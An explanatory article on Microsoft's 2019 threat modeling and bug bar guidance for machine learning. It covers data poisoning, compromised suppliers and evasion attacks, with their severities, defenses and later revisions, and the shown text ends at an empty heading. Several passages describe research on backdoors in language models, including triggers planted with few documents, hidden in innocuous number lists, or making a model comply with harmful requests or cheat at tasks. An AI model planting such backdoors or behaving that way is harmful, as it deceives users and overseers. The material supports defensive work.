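# Microsoft's 2019 bug bar and threat modeling guidance for AI and machine learning

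## The two documents and how Microsoft rates security flaws

In December 2019 Microsoft released two guidance documents about attacks on machine learning, software that learns its behavior from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. An attacker might slip corrupted examples into that data, alter an image so that a finished model misreads it, or recover private records by sending a model many queries. Andrew Marshall, Jugal Parikh, Emre Kiciman and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar wrote both documents for an internal Microsoft committee on AI and ethics. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) tells engineers at the design stage what to ask about a system and what to fix. *AI/ML Pivots to the Security Development Lifecycle Bug Bar* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) is for the staff who handle reports of attacks and must decide how serious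 each one is. Both add to practices Microsoft already had for ordinary software.

### The Security Development Lifecycle and the bug bar

The Security Development Lifecycle (SDL) is Microsoft's company-wide set of security practices and requirements for building software. It grew out of the company's response to the CodeRed worm, which got into Microsoft's web server software in July 2001 through an error in a single line of code. In January 2002, Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months while security experts and developers worked together to fix known bugs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), by Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, reports that vulnerabilities then fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between SQL Server 2000 and SQL Server 2005. These are before-and-after counts of reported vulnerabilities in successive products, so they cannot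 isolate the SDL's effect. By the time of the paper, 122 organizations had adopted the SDL in some form.

Threat modeling is one of the SDL's practices. Engineers work out what an attacker could target in a system, how, and what to do about it, ideally before building anything. They pay most attention to trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass between parts of the system that the engineers trust to different degrees. The point where a web form feeds a database is a simple example, since anyone can type into the form and the database must not execute whatever they enter. To avoid overlooking a kind of attack, Microsoft's engineers have long used a checklist called STRIDE: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action that nobody can then prove), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege.

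The bug bar is used later, once somebody has found a flaw. It is a table that assigns a severity (Critical, Important, Moderate or Low) to each kind of flaw, so that responders do not have to argue every case from scratch. Microsoft's *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)* is a 2018 illustration for outside readers, not the exact internal process. It has rows for five of the six STRIDE classes, all except repudiation.

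Three of its ratings for servers matter for machine learning. Elevation of privilege means running code or gaining powers that the owner never granted. This is Critical if an anonymous attacker can do it over the network, and normally Important if the attacker has to log in first. A flaw that discloses personal data, including through covert collection, is Important, while one that reveals only that a certain file exists is Moderate.

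Denial of service has no single rating. The severity depends on whether the attacker is anonymous, on how common the affected feature is, and on how long the damage lasts:

| Attacker | Feature affected | Permanent | Temporary, amplified | Temporary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Default or common | Important | Important | Moderate |
| Anonymous | Special configuration | Important | Important | Low |
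| Authenticated | Default or common | Moderate | Moderate | Low |
| Authenticated | Special configuration | Moderate | Low | Low |

A permanent outage is one that forces the system to restart or requires an administrator to repair it. An amplified attack does far more damage than the effort it takes, such as a 10-byte packet that triggers a 2048k response. Flaws are rated lower if the attacker has to log in, probably because an authenticated attack, as defined, implies that some log can identify the attacker. The one exception is that a flaw is rated Important if a logged-in attacker can use it to cause a lasting outage of a high-value asset, such as the server that controls a whole company's logins.

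Microsoft's current Windows classification still includes all three ratings. The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), the team that handles vulnerability reports, uses this classification to triage them.

### Where the machine-learning guidance came from

The two documents build on an earlier paper, "Securing the Future of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning at Microsoft", according to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020). Microsoft (2019) announced the paper in February 2019 as the product of a partnership with its AI and Research group, and addressed it to security engineering leaders across the industry. On a later download page, Microsoft (2024) describes the paper as "early thinking" on how to protect customers, data and algorithms from abuse, trolling and extraction.

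The vocabulary comes from another paper, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), which lists 11 deliberate attacks and 6 accidental failures. In an accidental failure there is no attacker, and the system does something formally correct but unsafe, such as earning its training reward in a way its designers didn't intend. The five authors, from Microsoft and Harvard, revised the list after trying it with teams inside Microsoft and 23 outside partners. For each attack they noted what it compromises (the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability), how much the attacker must know beforehand, and whether the attacker breaks any ordinary rule of access.

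Seven of the 11 attacks involve no breach of access or trust in the usual sense. Someone who copies a model by querying it, for example, sends the same sort of request as a paying customer. The other four attacks do involve such a breach, through a malicious provider, a corrupted supply chain, a backdoor or a conventional software bug. The ordinary bug bar is a poor fit for the first seven because its ratings depend heavily on who logged in and what privileges they gained.

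During the trials, Siva Kumar and colleagues also saw that developers and lawyers tended to interpret machine-learning failures as software attacks they already knew, such as data theft. Siva Kumar's team responded by stressing the differences. Marshall and his co-authors, who included Siva Kumar, instead used this habit, giving nearly every attack a conventional counterpart.

Both guidance documents are dated November 2019, but Microsoft first made them public on 6 December, in collaboration with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society. Microsoft announced them that day in a blog post, *Solving the challenge of securing AI and machine learning systems* (2019), where it called the Failure Modes taxonomy the centerpiece and credited the two guidance documents to AETHER, its committee on AI and Ethics in Engineering and Research.

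### The threat modeling document

Security engineers and data scientists rarely have each other's skills. Marshall and colleagues wanted the two groups to be able to discuss attacks in a structured way without having to learn each other's field. The first part of the document is a set of questions for security reviews, written for both groups. The second part catalogs threats and defenses, mainly for the data scientists who would have to implement the defenses. The guidance covers products built around machine learning and products that only call someone else's AI service.

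The review questions fall into three groups, under a heading about changing the way engineers view trust boundaries. The questions on training data start from the assumption that an attacker has already compromised both the data and whoever supplies it, so the review includes data stores that a team might have treated as safe because they were internal. These questions cover how the team would know if someone had tampered with the data, whether the model learns from what users type, and whether the team could quarantine the bad entries and go back to an earlier version of the model.

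Another group of questions covers harm to customers, online or in the physical world. Reviewers ask what it would take for the model to lock out legitimate users, what trolling would look like for this product, and what would happen if someone copied the model or worked out that a certain person's record was in its training data.

The remaining group covers dependencies, meaning everyone who supplies part of the system or can build on it. A partner with valid credentials could put a new front end on a Microsoft service and use it to cause harm, so the team should know whether it can cut off access promptly. The team should also list its outside data providers and ready-made models, say how it verifies them, and collect news stories about attacks on similar products.

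Each group ends with pointers to the relevant catalogue entries, so that a reader with a worrying answer can look up a defense. The catalogue numbers 11 threats in the same order as the taxonomy's deliberate attacks: input perturbation, data poisoning, model inversion, membership inference, model stealing, reprogramming, adversarial examples in the physical world, malicious providers who recover training data, supply chain attacks, backdoors, and ordinary bugs in the underlying software. Perturbation has four variants and poisoning has two, so there are 15 entries. An entry typically contains a description, examples, mitigations, a "traditional parallel" and a severity.

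The parallel connects a new attack to the old bug bar. A responder who has never seen a model inversion attack, in which someone reconstructs private training data from a model's answers, still knows what covert information disclosure is and that it is rated Important. Marshall and colleagues explicitly apply the standard bug bar to inversion, rating it Important by default and Critical if the data is sensitive or personal. The parallel for indiscriminate data poisoning is authenticated denial of service against a high-value asset, and both are rated Important.

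Other parallels are looser. Two variants of perturbation are rated Important and compared to "non-persistent denial of service", but in the ordinary matrix a temporary outage reaches Important only when the attacker is anonymous and the effect is amplified. The guidance gives no rule for getting from parallel to rating, and the ratings probably relied on judgment where the parallels were inexact. They are generally high, and none is Low. Six of the 15 entries are Critical without qualification, three are Important, and five depend on circumstances. Membership inference has no security rating because the guidance classes it as a privacy issue.

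### The bug bar supplement and its missing column

The companion document is much shorter, with a single table of nine rows. Marshall and colleagues describe it as a supplement to the existing bug bar and restrict it to deliberate attacks that would lead to a security incident or a fix, which leaves out the taxonomy's six accidental failures. The threat modeling document has 11 threats because it treats backdoors and data-stealing providers separately, while the supplement has one row for a backdoored algorithm from a malicious provider. It also includes ordinary software bugs, which the standard bug bar already covers.

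Bug bars assign severities to security flaws, but as of March 2026 the bug bar supplement had none of its own. It listed each threat with its description, risks and examples, and referred readers to a separate MSRC table for severity levels. In the taxonomy paper, however, Siva Kumar and colleagues tell engineers that the bug bar "provides a rating for each ML vulnerability". MSRC introduced its table in August 2023, so the supplement's reference to it can't be older than that. Microsoft may have dropped the old ratings when it added the reference, but no early copy has been found to confirm this. The following sections therefore take the 2019 severities from the threat modeling document, and it is unknown whether the supplement once gave the same ones.

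### How far the guidance reached

Accounts of the guidance's standing inside Microsoft differ somewhat. Siva Kumar and colleagues write in the taxonomy paper that the company changed its development process "for its entire organization". They say that all engineers building machine-learning systems had a threat model to apply before deployment, and that incident responders had a standard way to classify what they found. A year later, Marshall gave a more modest picture in *Threat Modeling for Adversarial ML* (2020), the 9 December episode of a Microsoft podcast. He described the threat modeling document as a foundational piece of security education. He said detections were "very primitive, if they exist at all" and mitigations were "very bespoke", so a team that needed a mitigation would probably have to design it for its own service, which no company could do at scale.

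Marshall said his team, which owned the SDL, tried not to introduce a security requirement unless it had some automation ready, so that engineers could run a tool and fix the errors instead of filling in another manual attestation. For machine learning, he hoped for protections like those that Microsoft's Visual Studio compiles into a program by default, without the developer having to know about them.

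The two accounts are compatible if the 2019 change gave every engineer a reference to use in reviews but few enforceable obligations. Marshall never said that threat modeling for machine learning was optional, but the team avoided requirements without tools, and the field had hardly any tools, so the team cannot have imposed many requirements. The document supports this reading. Marshall and colleagues introduce its mitigations as steps "in use today", but for two of the 11 threats, the main remedy they name is one that Microsoft had yet to research. The supplement stayed in circulation, and Microsoft's *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021) still recommended the bug bar to incident responders.

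Other organizations were even less prepared. For their 2020 paper on industry practice, Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organizations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees. At each one, they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, who were sometimes the same person. Every organization knew the SDL from ordinary software, but only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Many security analysts assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already secure against such attacks.

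Of the 25 organizations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they did not have the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Three others, all government bodies, gave no usable answer. The paper's introduction puts the figure at 25 of 28, which Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* repeated in October 2020. The detailed results support 22 of 25. The larger figure seems to include the three government bodies among those that said no.

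Each organization also picked the one attack that would hurt it most. Poisoning got 10 votes, model stealing 6, model inversion and backdoors 4 each, membership inference 3 and adversarial examples 2. That makes 29 votes from 28 organizations, an error that remains in the third version of the paper. The table of organizations by sector also adds up to 29, so perhaps one organization was counted twice. One extra vote would not change which attack came first.

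The study has larger weaknesses. Its sample contained no startups, and most of the organizations were based in the United States or Europe. All eight authors worked at Microsoft, and two of them, Marshall and Siva Kumar, had just published guidance of the kind the respondents said they lacked. But most of the organizations were in security-sensitive fields and had relatively mature investments in machine learning, so organizations in a broader sample would probably have been less ready.

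### The 2023 severity table

MSRC replaced the approach by analogy in August 2023 with a Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) sets out three new categories:

- **Inference manipulation** covers attacks that change a model's response to a single request and leave the model itself alone. Altered inputs belong here, and so do injected instructions.
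- **Model manipulation** covers interference during training, whether with the data, the training code or the model's design.
- **Inferential information disclosure** covers attacks that deduce something about the training data, the model or another user's inputs from the way the model behaves.

In the first two categories, severity depends on the consequences. In 2023, a manipulated answer that only the attacker sees was out of scope, while one that reaches other users or is used in a decision about them rates higher. In the disclosure category, severity depends on the sensitivity of the information, which Microsoft sorts into four classes from Highly Confidential down to Public. A disclosure finding counts only if the attacker can infer the information with enough confidence. The same technique can therefore receive different ratings in two products. The 2019 guidance let ratings vary somewhat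 in this way for a few threats, including inversion, but set most ratings by the type of attack.

The older bug bar still applies to whatever it already covered. Microsoft explains that downloading a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from a badly configured storage account is information disclosure, and that editing the stored weights is tampering. Model theft falls under the new table only if the attacker reconstructs the model from its answers.

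In February 2026, Microsoft extended the SDL itself to AI, with work in six areas: threat modeling, observability, protection of AI memory, identity and access control for agents, model publishing, and shutdown mechanisms (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft says it did this because AI systems break down the trust boundaries that conventional software relies on, since prompts, plugins, retrieved data and outside services can all carry malicious content into the same system.

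## Data poisoning and compromised suppliers

A company trained a machine-learning model on daily trading data from a futures market, apparently for oil. It relied on the model to choose drilling sites, bid for drilling rights, and bet on whether prices would rise or fall. Then someone broke into one of the firms that supplied the data and corrupted its figures. Neither firm noticed because the supplier's website stayed up and its feed kept arriving over a secure channel. As the bad data built up in the model, the company drilled in the wrong places and took the wrong side of trades.

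Andrew Marshall told this story on Microsoft's podcast in December 2020 and said it had happened to a customer. He gave no names or losses and was vague about the commodity ("Let's just say it was oil"), so outsiders can't check the story. A year earlier, Marshall and colleagues had used a slightly different version as an example in the threat modeling document. In that version, the company scrapes a trusted website for oil futures data, and the attacker gets into the site through SQL injection (entering database commands in a field meant for ordinary text).

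### The oil case in a design review

One of the review questions is how the team secures the connection between the model and an online data source. The company had a secure channel, so its answer would have been falsely reassuring. The channel only protected the data in transit, and the data was already bad when it left the supplier.

The follow-up questions are better. One is whether a supplier has a way to tell its customers about a compromise and is capable of doing so. The supplier in this case couldn't have warned anyone, because it didn't know. Another is how the team would find out that someone had tampered with the data, or that the model's outputs were wrong when no error appeared. The company seems to have had no answer, since by Marshall's account nobody learns of such an attack "until it blows up in your face". Engineers are also asked how they would attack their own data sources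 to harm a competitor, which leads them to the weakest supplier.

Marshall and colleagues recommend measuring the training data daily, with an alert when its distribution shifts. Attacks are hard to detect this way in a futures market, because a war or a storm can move prices as abruptly as an attacker can, and a patient attacker can move them slowly enough that the false figures come to look normal. On the podcast, Marshall described a more precise test, which looks for parts of the incoming data that drift away from the rest. The company took feeds from several suppliers, so this test could have worked well. A real price shock shows up in every feed, while a break-in at one supplier affects only that supplier's figures.

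Once the company had found the problem, it would have had to establish how much of the data was bad, quarantine that part and retrain the model. Without a record of where each entry came from and when, it would have had to throw out everything collected since some unknown date. The review questions include whether the team could trace a problem to the point where it entered the dataset. Marshall also wondered which other customers of the same supplier, such as hedge funds, had trained on the corrupted data and never found out.

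### Two kinds of poisoning and their ratings

Marshall and colleagues list the oil case under indiscriminate poisoning, in which the attacker tries to ruin the quality of a whole dataset. They rate indiscriminate poisoning Important and targeted poisoning Critical. In targeted poisoning, the attacker makes a model misclassify particular cases so that a system does something the attacker wants or fails to do something it should.

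Microsoft's example of a targeted attack involves a malware detector that learns from files people submit. Without needing a stolen password, the attacker submits a legitimate antivirus program and reports it as malware. If the detector learns from the false report, it flags the program on customers' machines, and they lose its protection.

The traditional parallel for targeted poisoning is a trojaned host, a machine on a company's network that an attacker secretly controls and can keep using. Targeted poisoning persists in a similar way, because the model will probably relearn the same error each time the company retrains it, until someone removes the poisoned data.

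Microsoft rates indiscriminate poisoning as Important, the same as its parallel, authenticated denial of service against a high-value asset. The parallel fits the oil case poorly because no system went down and the model kept producing answers. Microsoft's ordinary bug bar for Windows servers has a closer match under tampering. It rates a lasting change to system data in a common scenario as Important, and one of its examples is a logged-in attacker altering a database by SQL injection. The Important rating for poisoning therefore holds up, even if Marshall and colleagues chose the weaker of two arguments for it.

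A bigger difficulty is that the severity depends on what the attacker wanted. Marshall said it was still unclear who had attacked the oil company's supplier and whether they were after the people building models from its data. If they were, the attack was arguably targeted, and the rating rises to Critical. A responder has to assign a severity within days and may never learn the motive. The bug bar supplement doesn't help, because Marshall and colleagues put both kinds of poisoning in one row, along with the antivirus and futures examples.

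The severity line also doesn't account for the amount of harm. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a model that predicts how much warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, a patient should take. Without access to the original data or knowledge of the algorithm, the researchers made 8% of the training data malicious and changed the dose by 75.06% for half of the patients. Too much warfarin can cause fatal bleeding, and too little can let clots form. Yet the attack disrupted predictions broadly instead of targeting particular patients, so it counts as indiscriminate poisoning and would get the lower rating. A sensible reviewer would probably raise the rating, since the threat modeling document elsewhere calls any scenario that could physically harm users a catastrophic risk.

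### The later rating and its removal

The MSRC classification avoided both problems. In Microsoft's November 2024 table, poisoning is Critical if the affected model makes decisions about other users or produces content they see directly. If the poisoning affects only the attacker, it is rated Low. The rating doesn't depend on the attacker's motive or the number of wrong answers. The table applies to Microsoft's own products, but by the same test the warfarin attack and the oil case would both be Critical.

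Microsoft has since dropped the model manipulation category. In late 2024 it was still offering outside researchers up to $30,000 for a Critical flaw of this kind in its Copilot assistant. According to the revision history of Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, the company removed model manipulation from the list of awards on 16 September 2025 "to align with" the AI classification, which implies that the classification had already dropped it. The category is also missing from a June 2026 copy of the classification, so its absence there is not a copying error.

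Microsoft gives no reason for the change. One guess is that outsiders could rarely demonstrate such a flaw in Copilot, since they have no access to its training and the program tells them to report vulnerabilities in OpenAI's model to OpenAI. MSRC would now presumably rate a report of poisoning under the ordinary tampering ratings or use its own judgment, which was the 2024 table's rule for anything it didn't list.

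### How the 2019 defenses work

Marshall and colleagues call data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, partly because it had no standard detections or mitigations. Besides daily drift measurement, they recommend several ways to find bad data or limit its influence:

- **Sanitization** removes suspicious records before training. A simple version rejects entries that are malformed, fall outside a plausible range or lie far from everything else in the dataset.
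- **Bagging** trains many copies of a model, each on a random sample of the data, and then averages their answers or takes a vote. With the usual way of sampling, any one record is missing from about a third of the samples, so a few extreme records can't sway every copy.
- **Reject on negative impact** tests whether a record does harm. The team trains one model without the record and another with it, then compares them on test data it trusts. If accuracy falls by more than a set amount, the record goes. This takes a lot of computing, since each candidate record or batch needs its own training run.
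- **Robust learning** uses algorithms that tolerate some bad data. The one Marshall and colleagues describe, for linear regression, first estimates the simple underlying pattern that genuine records share and then prunes the records that don't fit it. Its designers also proved a limit on how large the expected prediction error can get.

All of these depend to some degree on Marshall and colleagues' stated assumption that poisoning "injects outlying training samples". The bad records must either look different from the good ones or visibly make the model worse. That may well have been true of the warfarin attack, which had to distort the doses of half the patients, but it is much less true of a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

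### Recent evidence on whether poison stands out

An attacker can poison a model with very few documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to make each model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

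For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. No daily measurement of the whole dataset would detect a change that small. Reject on negative impact would probably miss the poisoned documents as well, because removing one of the 250 makes little difference and the model behaves normally on any test that doesn't include the trigger.

A filter that reads each document separately might still have caught these, since they contained long stretches of random text. In smaller experiments, Souly and colleagues also got the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, and with one planted during fine-tuning (later training on a smaller dataset) that made a model comply with harmful requests. The models are small by current standards and the attacks had simple goals, so it is unknown whether the number of poisoned documents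 needed stays near 250 for much larger models or subtler behavior.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) poisoned a model with data that contained nothing for a filter to find. They instructed one copy of the model to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests that mentioned a certain name. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned another copy on these lists alone, it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists from requests without the name, the model answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned the name, and never if it didn't. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect, so it came from adding the clean data.

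Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the trigger and the task always occur together, so either could predict the hidden trait, and the model tends to associate the trait with the task. Clean examples have the same task without the trigger or the trait. When they are added, the trigger predicts the trait better than the task does, and the model learns a backdoor.

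The number lists depend on an unusual effect, in which a model picks up traits from the output of another model with the same starting point. But Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern without that effect. They trained an image classifier on digits that carried a small white patch and a false label. Adding 9,000 correctly labeled digits without the patch raised the rate at which the patch fooled the classifier from 9.8% to 60.5%. In an experiment closer to a safety failure, they trained a model on examples of cheating at tasks, paired with an instruction that invited the cheating. Adding clean examples raised the rate of harmful answers under that instruction from 6.7% to 15.7%.

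The attack works best when the clean data closely resembles the poisoned data, and unrelated data weakens it. It also needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. But a supplier's batch usually ends up mixed with similar data from other sources, so a team that tests each new batch by training on it alone could pass one that becomes dangerous only after mixing.

These results weaken some parts of the 2019 guidance more than others. Drift alarms and outlier filters are still worth having against crude attacks, including the one on the oil company's supplier, but they offer little protection against a careful backdoor. The questions about provenance remain more useful. They don't reveal that a supplier was compromised, but a team that learns of it some other way can remove everything from that supplier, however normal the data looks. It should then retrain from a version that predates the bad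 data, as Marshall and colleagues advise, rather than simply add clean data. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text alone weakened a backdoor only slowly.

### Shared models, outside trainers and software flaws

Data providers are only one kind of supplier. Training a large model is expensive, so developers commonly download one that somebody else has trained and adapt it. An attacker who tampers with a popular model in a public collection can reach everyone who builds on it. In other cases a company pays an outside firm to train its model, and the firm delivers one with a backdoor, for example a malware detector that ignores a certain virus. Finally, the code around a model can have conventional flaws such as a buffer overflow, where too much input overwrites memory. Marshall and colleagues rate these threats alongside poisoning as follows:

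| Threat | Traditional parallel | 2019 severity | Row in the bug bar supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | Trojaned host | Critical | Shared with indiscriminate poisoning |
| Indiscriminate poisoning | Authenticated denial of service against a high-value asset | Important | Shared with targeted poisoning |
| Poisoned shared model | App store unknowingly hosting malware | Critical | Yes |
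| Backdoored model from an outside trainer | Compromised software update or certificate authority | Critical | None |
| Flaw in a software dependency | Compromised open-source component | Up to Critical | None |

The supplement's row for a backdoored algorithm does not cover a trojaned malware detector, because it describes a provider who recovers the customer's private training data. A responder would have to use the row for poisoning or the one for shared models instead.

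The advice on suppliers is sound but hard to follow. Marshall and colleagues tell teams to minimize outside models and data, and to train all sensitive models in-house. Yet they explain that developers reuse models because training takes so much data and computing power. They recommend strong authentication and encryption between a company's systems and its suppliers'. This protects a model during download but doesn't help if someone altered it beforehand. Training in-house doesn't remove the risk either if the data comes from the public web. They offer no way to repair a backdoored model, and once a team discovers the backdoor, it can't trust the model or any training data from that provider.

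Microsoft's guidance says that it is still easier to attack the software beneath a machine-learning system than the learning itself. The oil company case supports this, since the attacker who corrupted the company's model apparently did so through a conventional security hole in someone else's system.

### Other ways to look for threats

Adam Shostack, who wrote a textbook on threat modeling, reviewed the guidance on Shostack + Friends Blog in January 2020. He welcomed Microsoft's continued investment in threat modeling and said he offered his criticisms with sympathy because the problem was hard. But the heading about changing the way engineers view trust boundaries puzzled him. Training data comes from somewhere, he reasoned, so there is a trust boundary where it enters, and he asked why this was a new way of viewing boundaries rather than a reminder to track all of them. He suggested turning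 a question such as whether the team trains on user input into an instruction to draw a data flow diagram that includes the training data.

He is right that the concept is the same, and a diagram would have shown the oil company's supplier as an outside party. The guidance adds the assumption that the supplier is already compromised. A team could draw the boundary correctly, authenticate everything that crosses it and still train on false prices.

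Shostack also worried about timing. He thought that asking so many review questions implies that a security adviser arrives at the end of a project to check the work. He proposed asking about the future instead, such as how a team will know if someone poisons its data and what it will do when it takes on a new source. Marshall and colleagues do intend their questions for design reviews, but asking what telemetry a team has makes most sense once there is a system to monitor. Timing matters for poisoning because a team that hasn't recorded where its data came from can't easily reconstruct that later.

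Mauri and Damiani, in *STRIDE-AI*, object to starting from a list of attacks. They start from a system's assets, such as raw data, labeled data and test cases, and ask which security properties each one needs. They point out that Microsoft's approach doesn't define those properties. In their worked example, sensors at a renewable energy company's power stations send readings that a device on site signs digitally. The company labels the readings later, before passing them on to train a model that predicts equipment failures. The signatures prevent an attacker from injecting fake readings, but an attacker could still flip the labels, because they are added after the device signs the data.

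Microsoft's entry on poisoning recommends "integrity checking" without saying at which stage, so a team could satisfy it with the signatures alone. A team that examines its assets one by one is more likely to find the gap. However, Mauri and Damiani concede that identifying threats is of little use without guidance on choosing defenses, which their paper does not cover. Microsoft's catalog attaches defenses to nearly every threat, even if some are weak.

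*An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, divides a generic system into nine components, from raw data to outputs, and identifies 78 risks. McGraw and colleagues wanted to avoid chasing the "attack of the day". The first four of their top ten risks are adversarial examples, data poisoning, the gradual corruption of a system that keeps learning while in use, and the reuse of a compromised base model. The Microsoft catalog doesn't list the third separately. McGraw and colleagues also advise engineers to consider what fraction of the training data an attacker could control. That was reasonable in 2020, but the experiments with 250 documents suggest that the absolute number of poisoned documents matters more for backdoors in language models.

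Shostack also reviewed this analysis in *Threat Model Thursday* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He liked that it connects threats to parts of the design, but found that many of the 78 risks overlap and thought it worked better as a reference than as a tool for analyzing a system. Microsoft's list of 11 threats is easier to get through in a meeting. It is a reasonable place for a team with little time to start, as long as somebody also draws the path the data takes and asks who could change the data at each step.

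## Inputs altered to mislead a model

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input and leaves the finished model unchanged, whereas poisoning corrupts the model before anyone uses it. In the first example in the Failure Modes taxonomy, noise added to an X-ray changes a model's classification of the scan from normal to abnormal. The change can look like random noise to a person, but the attacker has designed it to exploit that particular model. Siva Kumar and colleagues also describe changed characters that make a translation system drop a word, and a doctored speech recording that a transcription system turns into completely different text.

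### Four variants and their ratings

Marshall and colleagues distinguish four variants. In targeted misclassification, the attacker submits an input that belongs to no legitimate class and gets the model to assign it to one, such as a picture of static that the model classifies as a diseased lung. In source/target misclassification, the attacker starts from a real input and forces a particular wrong label, for example to get a malicious email past a filter. In random misclassification, the attacker only needs the label to be wrong. Confidence reduction lowers the model's confidence in a correct answer, or floods staff with false alarms that they can't tell from real ones.

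The guidance treats physical-world attacks and reprogramming, which puts a model to work on a different task, as separate threats:

| Attack | Traditional parallel | 2019 severity |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted misclassification | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
| Source/target misclassification | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
| Random misclassification | Non-persistent denial of service | Important |
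| Confidence reduction | Non-persistent denial of service | Important |
| Adversarial example in the physical world | Elevation of privilege, remote code execution | Critical |
| Reprogramming | None (an "abuse scenario") | Important to Critical |

These distinctions are hard to apply to the X-ray case. The model has only two labels, so any normal scan it misreads is labeled "abnormal". The attack is Critical if the attacker wanted that label and Important if they would have accepted any error, but a responder can't tell which from the altered scan. Critical is the more sensible rating because a false finding can lead to needless surgery.

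### Whether the parallels hold

Marshall and colleagues compare the first two variants to elevation of privilege (EOP) because the attacker "is now in control of your model". This exaggerates the attacker's power, since someone who alters an X-ray controls one answer about one scan and gains no ability to run code, read files or change the model. In their general description of perturbation, they also say the result "isn't necessarily an access violation or EOP". The ordinary bug bar lowers remote EOP to Important when the attacker has to log in, but the 2019 guidance makes no such allowance. Fooling a spam filter or malware detector is more like bypassing a security feature, which Microsoft rates Important by default.

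Denial of service fits less well. A temporary outage without amplification is Moderate at most in the ordinary bug bar, and a misread X-ray isn't an outage, because the model keeps producing results.

The parallel works better for a flood of false alarms. A short burst of crafted inputs could leave analysts with hours of checking. This resembles an amplified attack, which the ordinary bug bar rates Important when the attacker is anonymous. The parallel also works for a trick Marshall and colleagues describe, in which trolls misuse a word until the system bans it and locks out legitimate users whose names match. If an administrator has to lift the ban, the bug bar would treat the outage as permanent and rate it Important if the trolls were anonymous.

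### Three of the recommended defenses

Feature squeezing compares the model's prediction on an input with its prediction on a simplified copy. A hospital might reduce an X-ray from 256 shades of gray to 16, which wipes out much of the fine noise but keeps the broad shapes. If p is the predicted probability that a scan is abnormal, x the scan and s(x) the squeezed copy, the system rejects the scan when |p(x) − p(s(x))| exceeds a chosen threshold. The numbers below are invented and assume a threshold of 0.30:

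| Scan | p(x) | p(s(x)) | Difference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, unaltered | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.03 | Accepted |
| Normal, altered | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.77 | Rejected |
| Faint fracture, unaltered | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 | Wrongly rejected |
| Normal, altered to survive squeezing | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.21 | Wrongly accepted |

The faint fracture fails the test because squeezing removes real detail along with the noise. Raising the threshold would let it through, but also more attacks. The last row shows the more serious weakness, which is that an attacker who guesses how the system squeezes images can check each candidate in its original and squeezed forms and keep one that fools the model in both.

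Adversarial training is meant to fix the model itself. The team takes a normal scan, finds noise that makes the current model classify it as abnormal, and adds the altered scan to the training data with the correct label. After more training, the model has different weak spots, so the team searches again. Marshall and colleagues explain that this can also smooth the model, so that a small change in the input produces only a small change in the output. But they recommend training on "known" adversarial samples, and a model trained to resist faint noise may still fail when an attacker crops the image or puts a sticker on it.

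Certified defenses can guarantee that no alteration up to a given size will mislead a model on a particular input. Finding the worst alteration of a scan is usually too hard to compute exactly, so the method that Marshall and colleagues cite solves an easier problem whose answer is at least as bad as the true worst case. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model reports an abnormality above 0.50, and the method proves that no change of up to 2% per pixel can push a certain scan above 0.41. That scan is then safe from every attack within the 2% limit, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. If the proven limit were 0.63, the team would not know whether the scan was safe. The team can also train the network to make these limits tighter. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes or the substitution of another patient's scan.

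The guidance also suggests a minimum time between queries, to slow attackers who work by trial and error. This doesn't hinder an attacker who tests inputs offline on a copy of the model. For malware detectors, the guidance recommends monotonic classifiers, in which padding a malicious file with harmless-looking features can't lower its suspicion score.

Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's products to find their weaknesses, began in 2018 by looking for conventional security flaws and ways to evade older kinds of models. By 2025, it had found that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically optimized ones, and sometimes better. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that optimized attacks require a lot of computing power and typically need full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't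 allow.

Bullwinkel and colleagues cite an earlier study of web pages that had fooled a machine-learning phishing detector. Among 100 suspicious examples, attackers had used tricks such as cropping, masking and stretching logos. A certificate of robustness to tiny pixel changes would not apply to any of these tricks. Bullwinkel and colleagues' experience suggests that the 2019 defenses address only a small part of what attackers try, though the group did not measure how well those defenses work.

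### Physical objects and repurposed models

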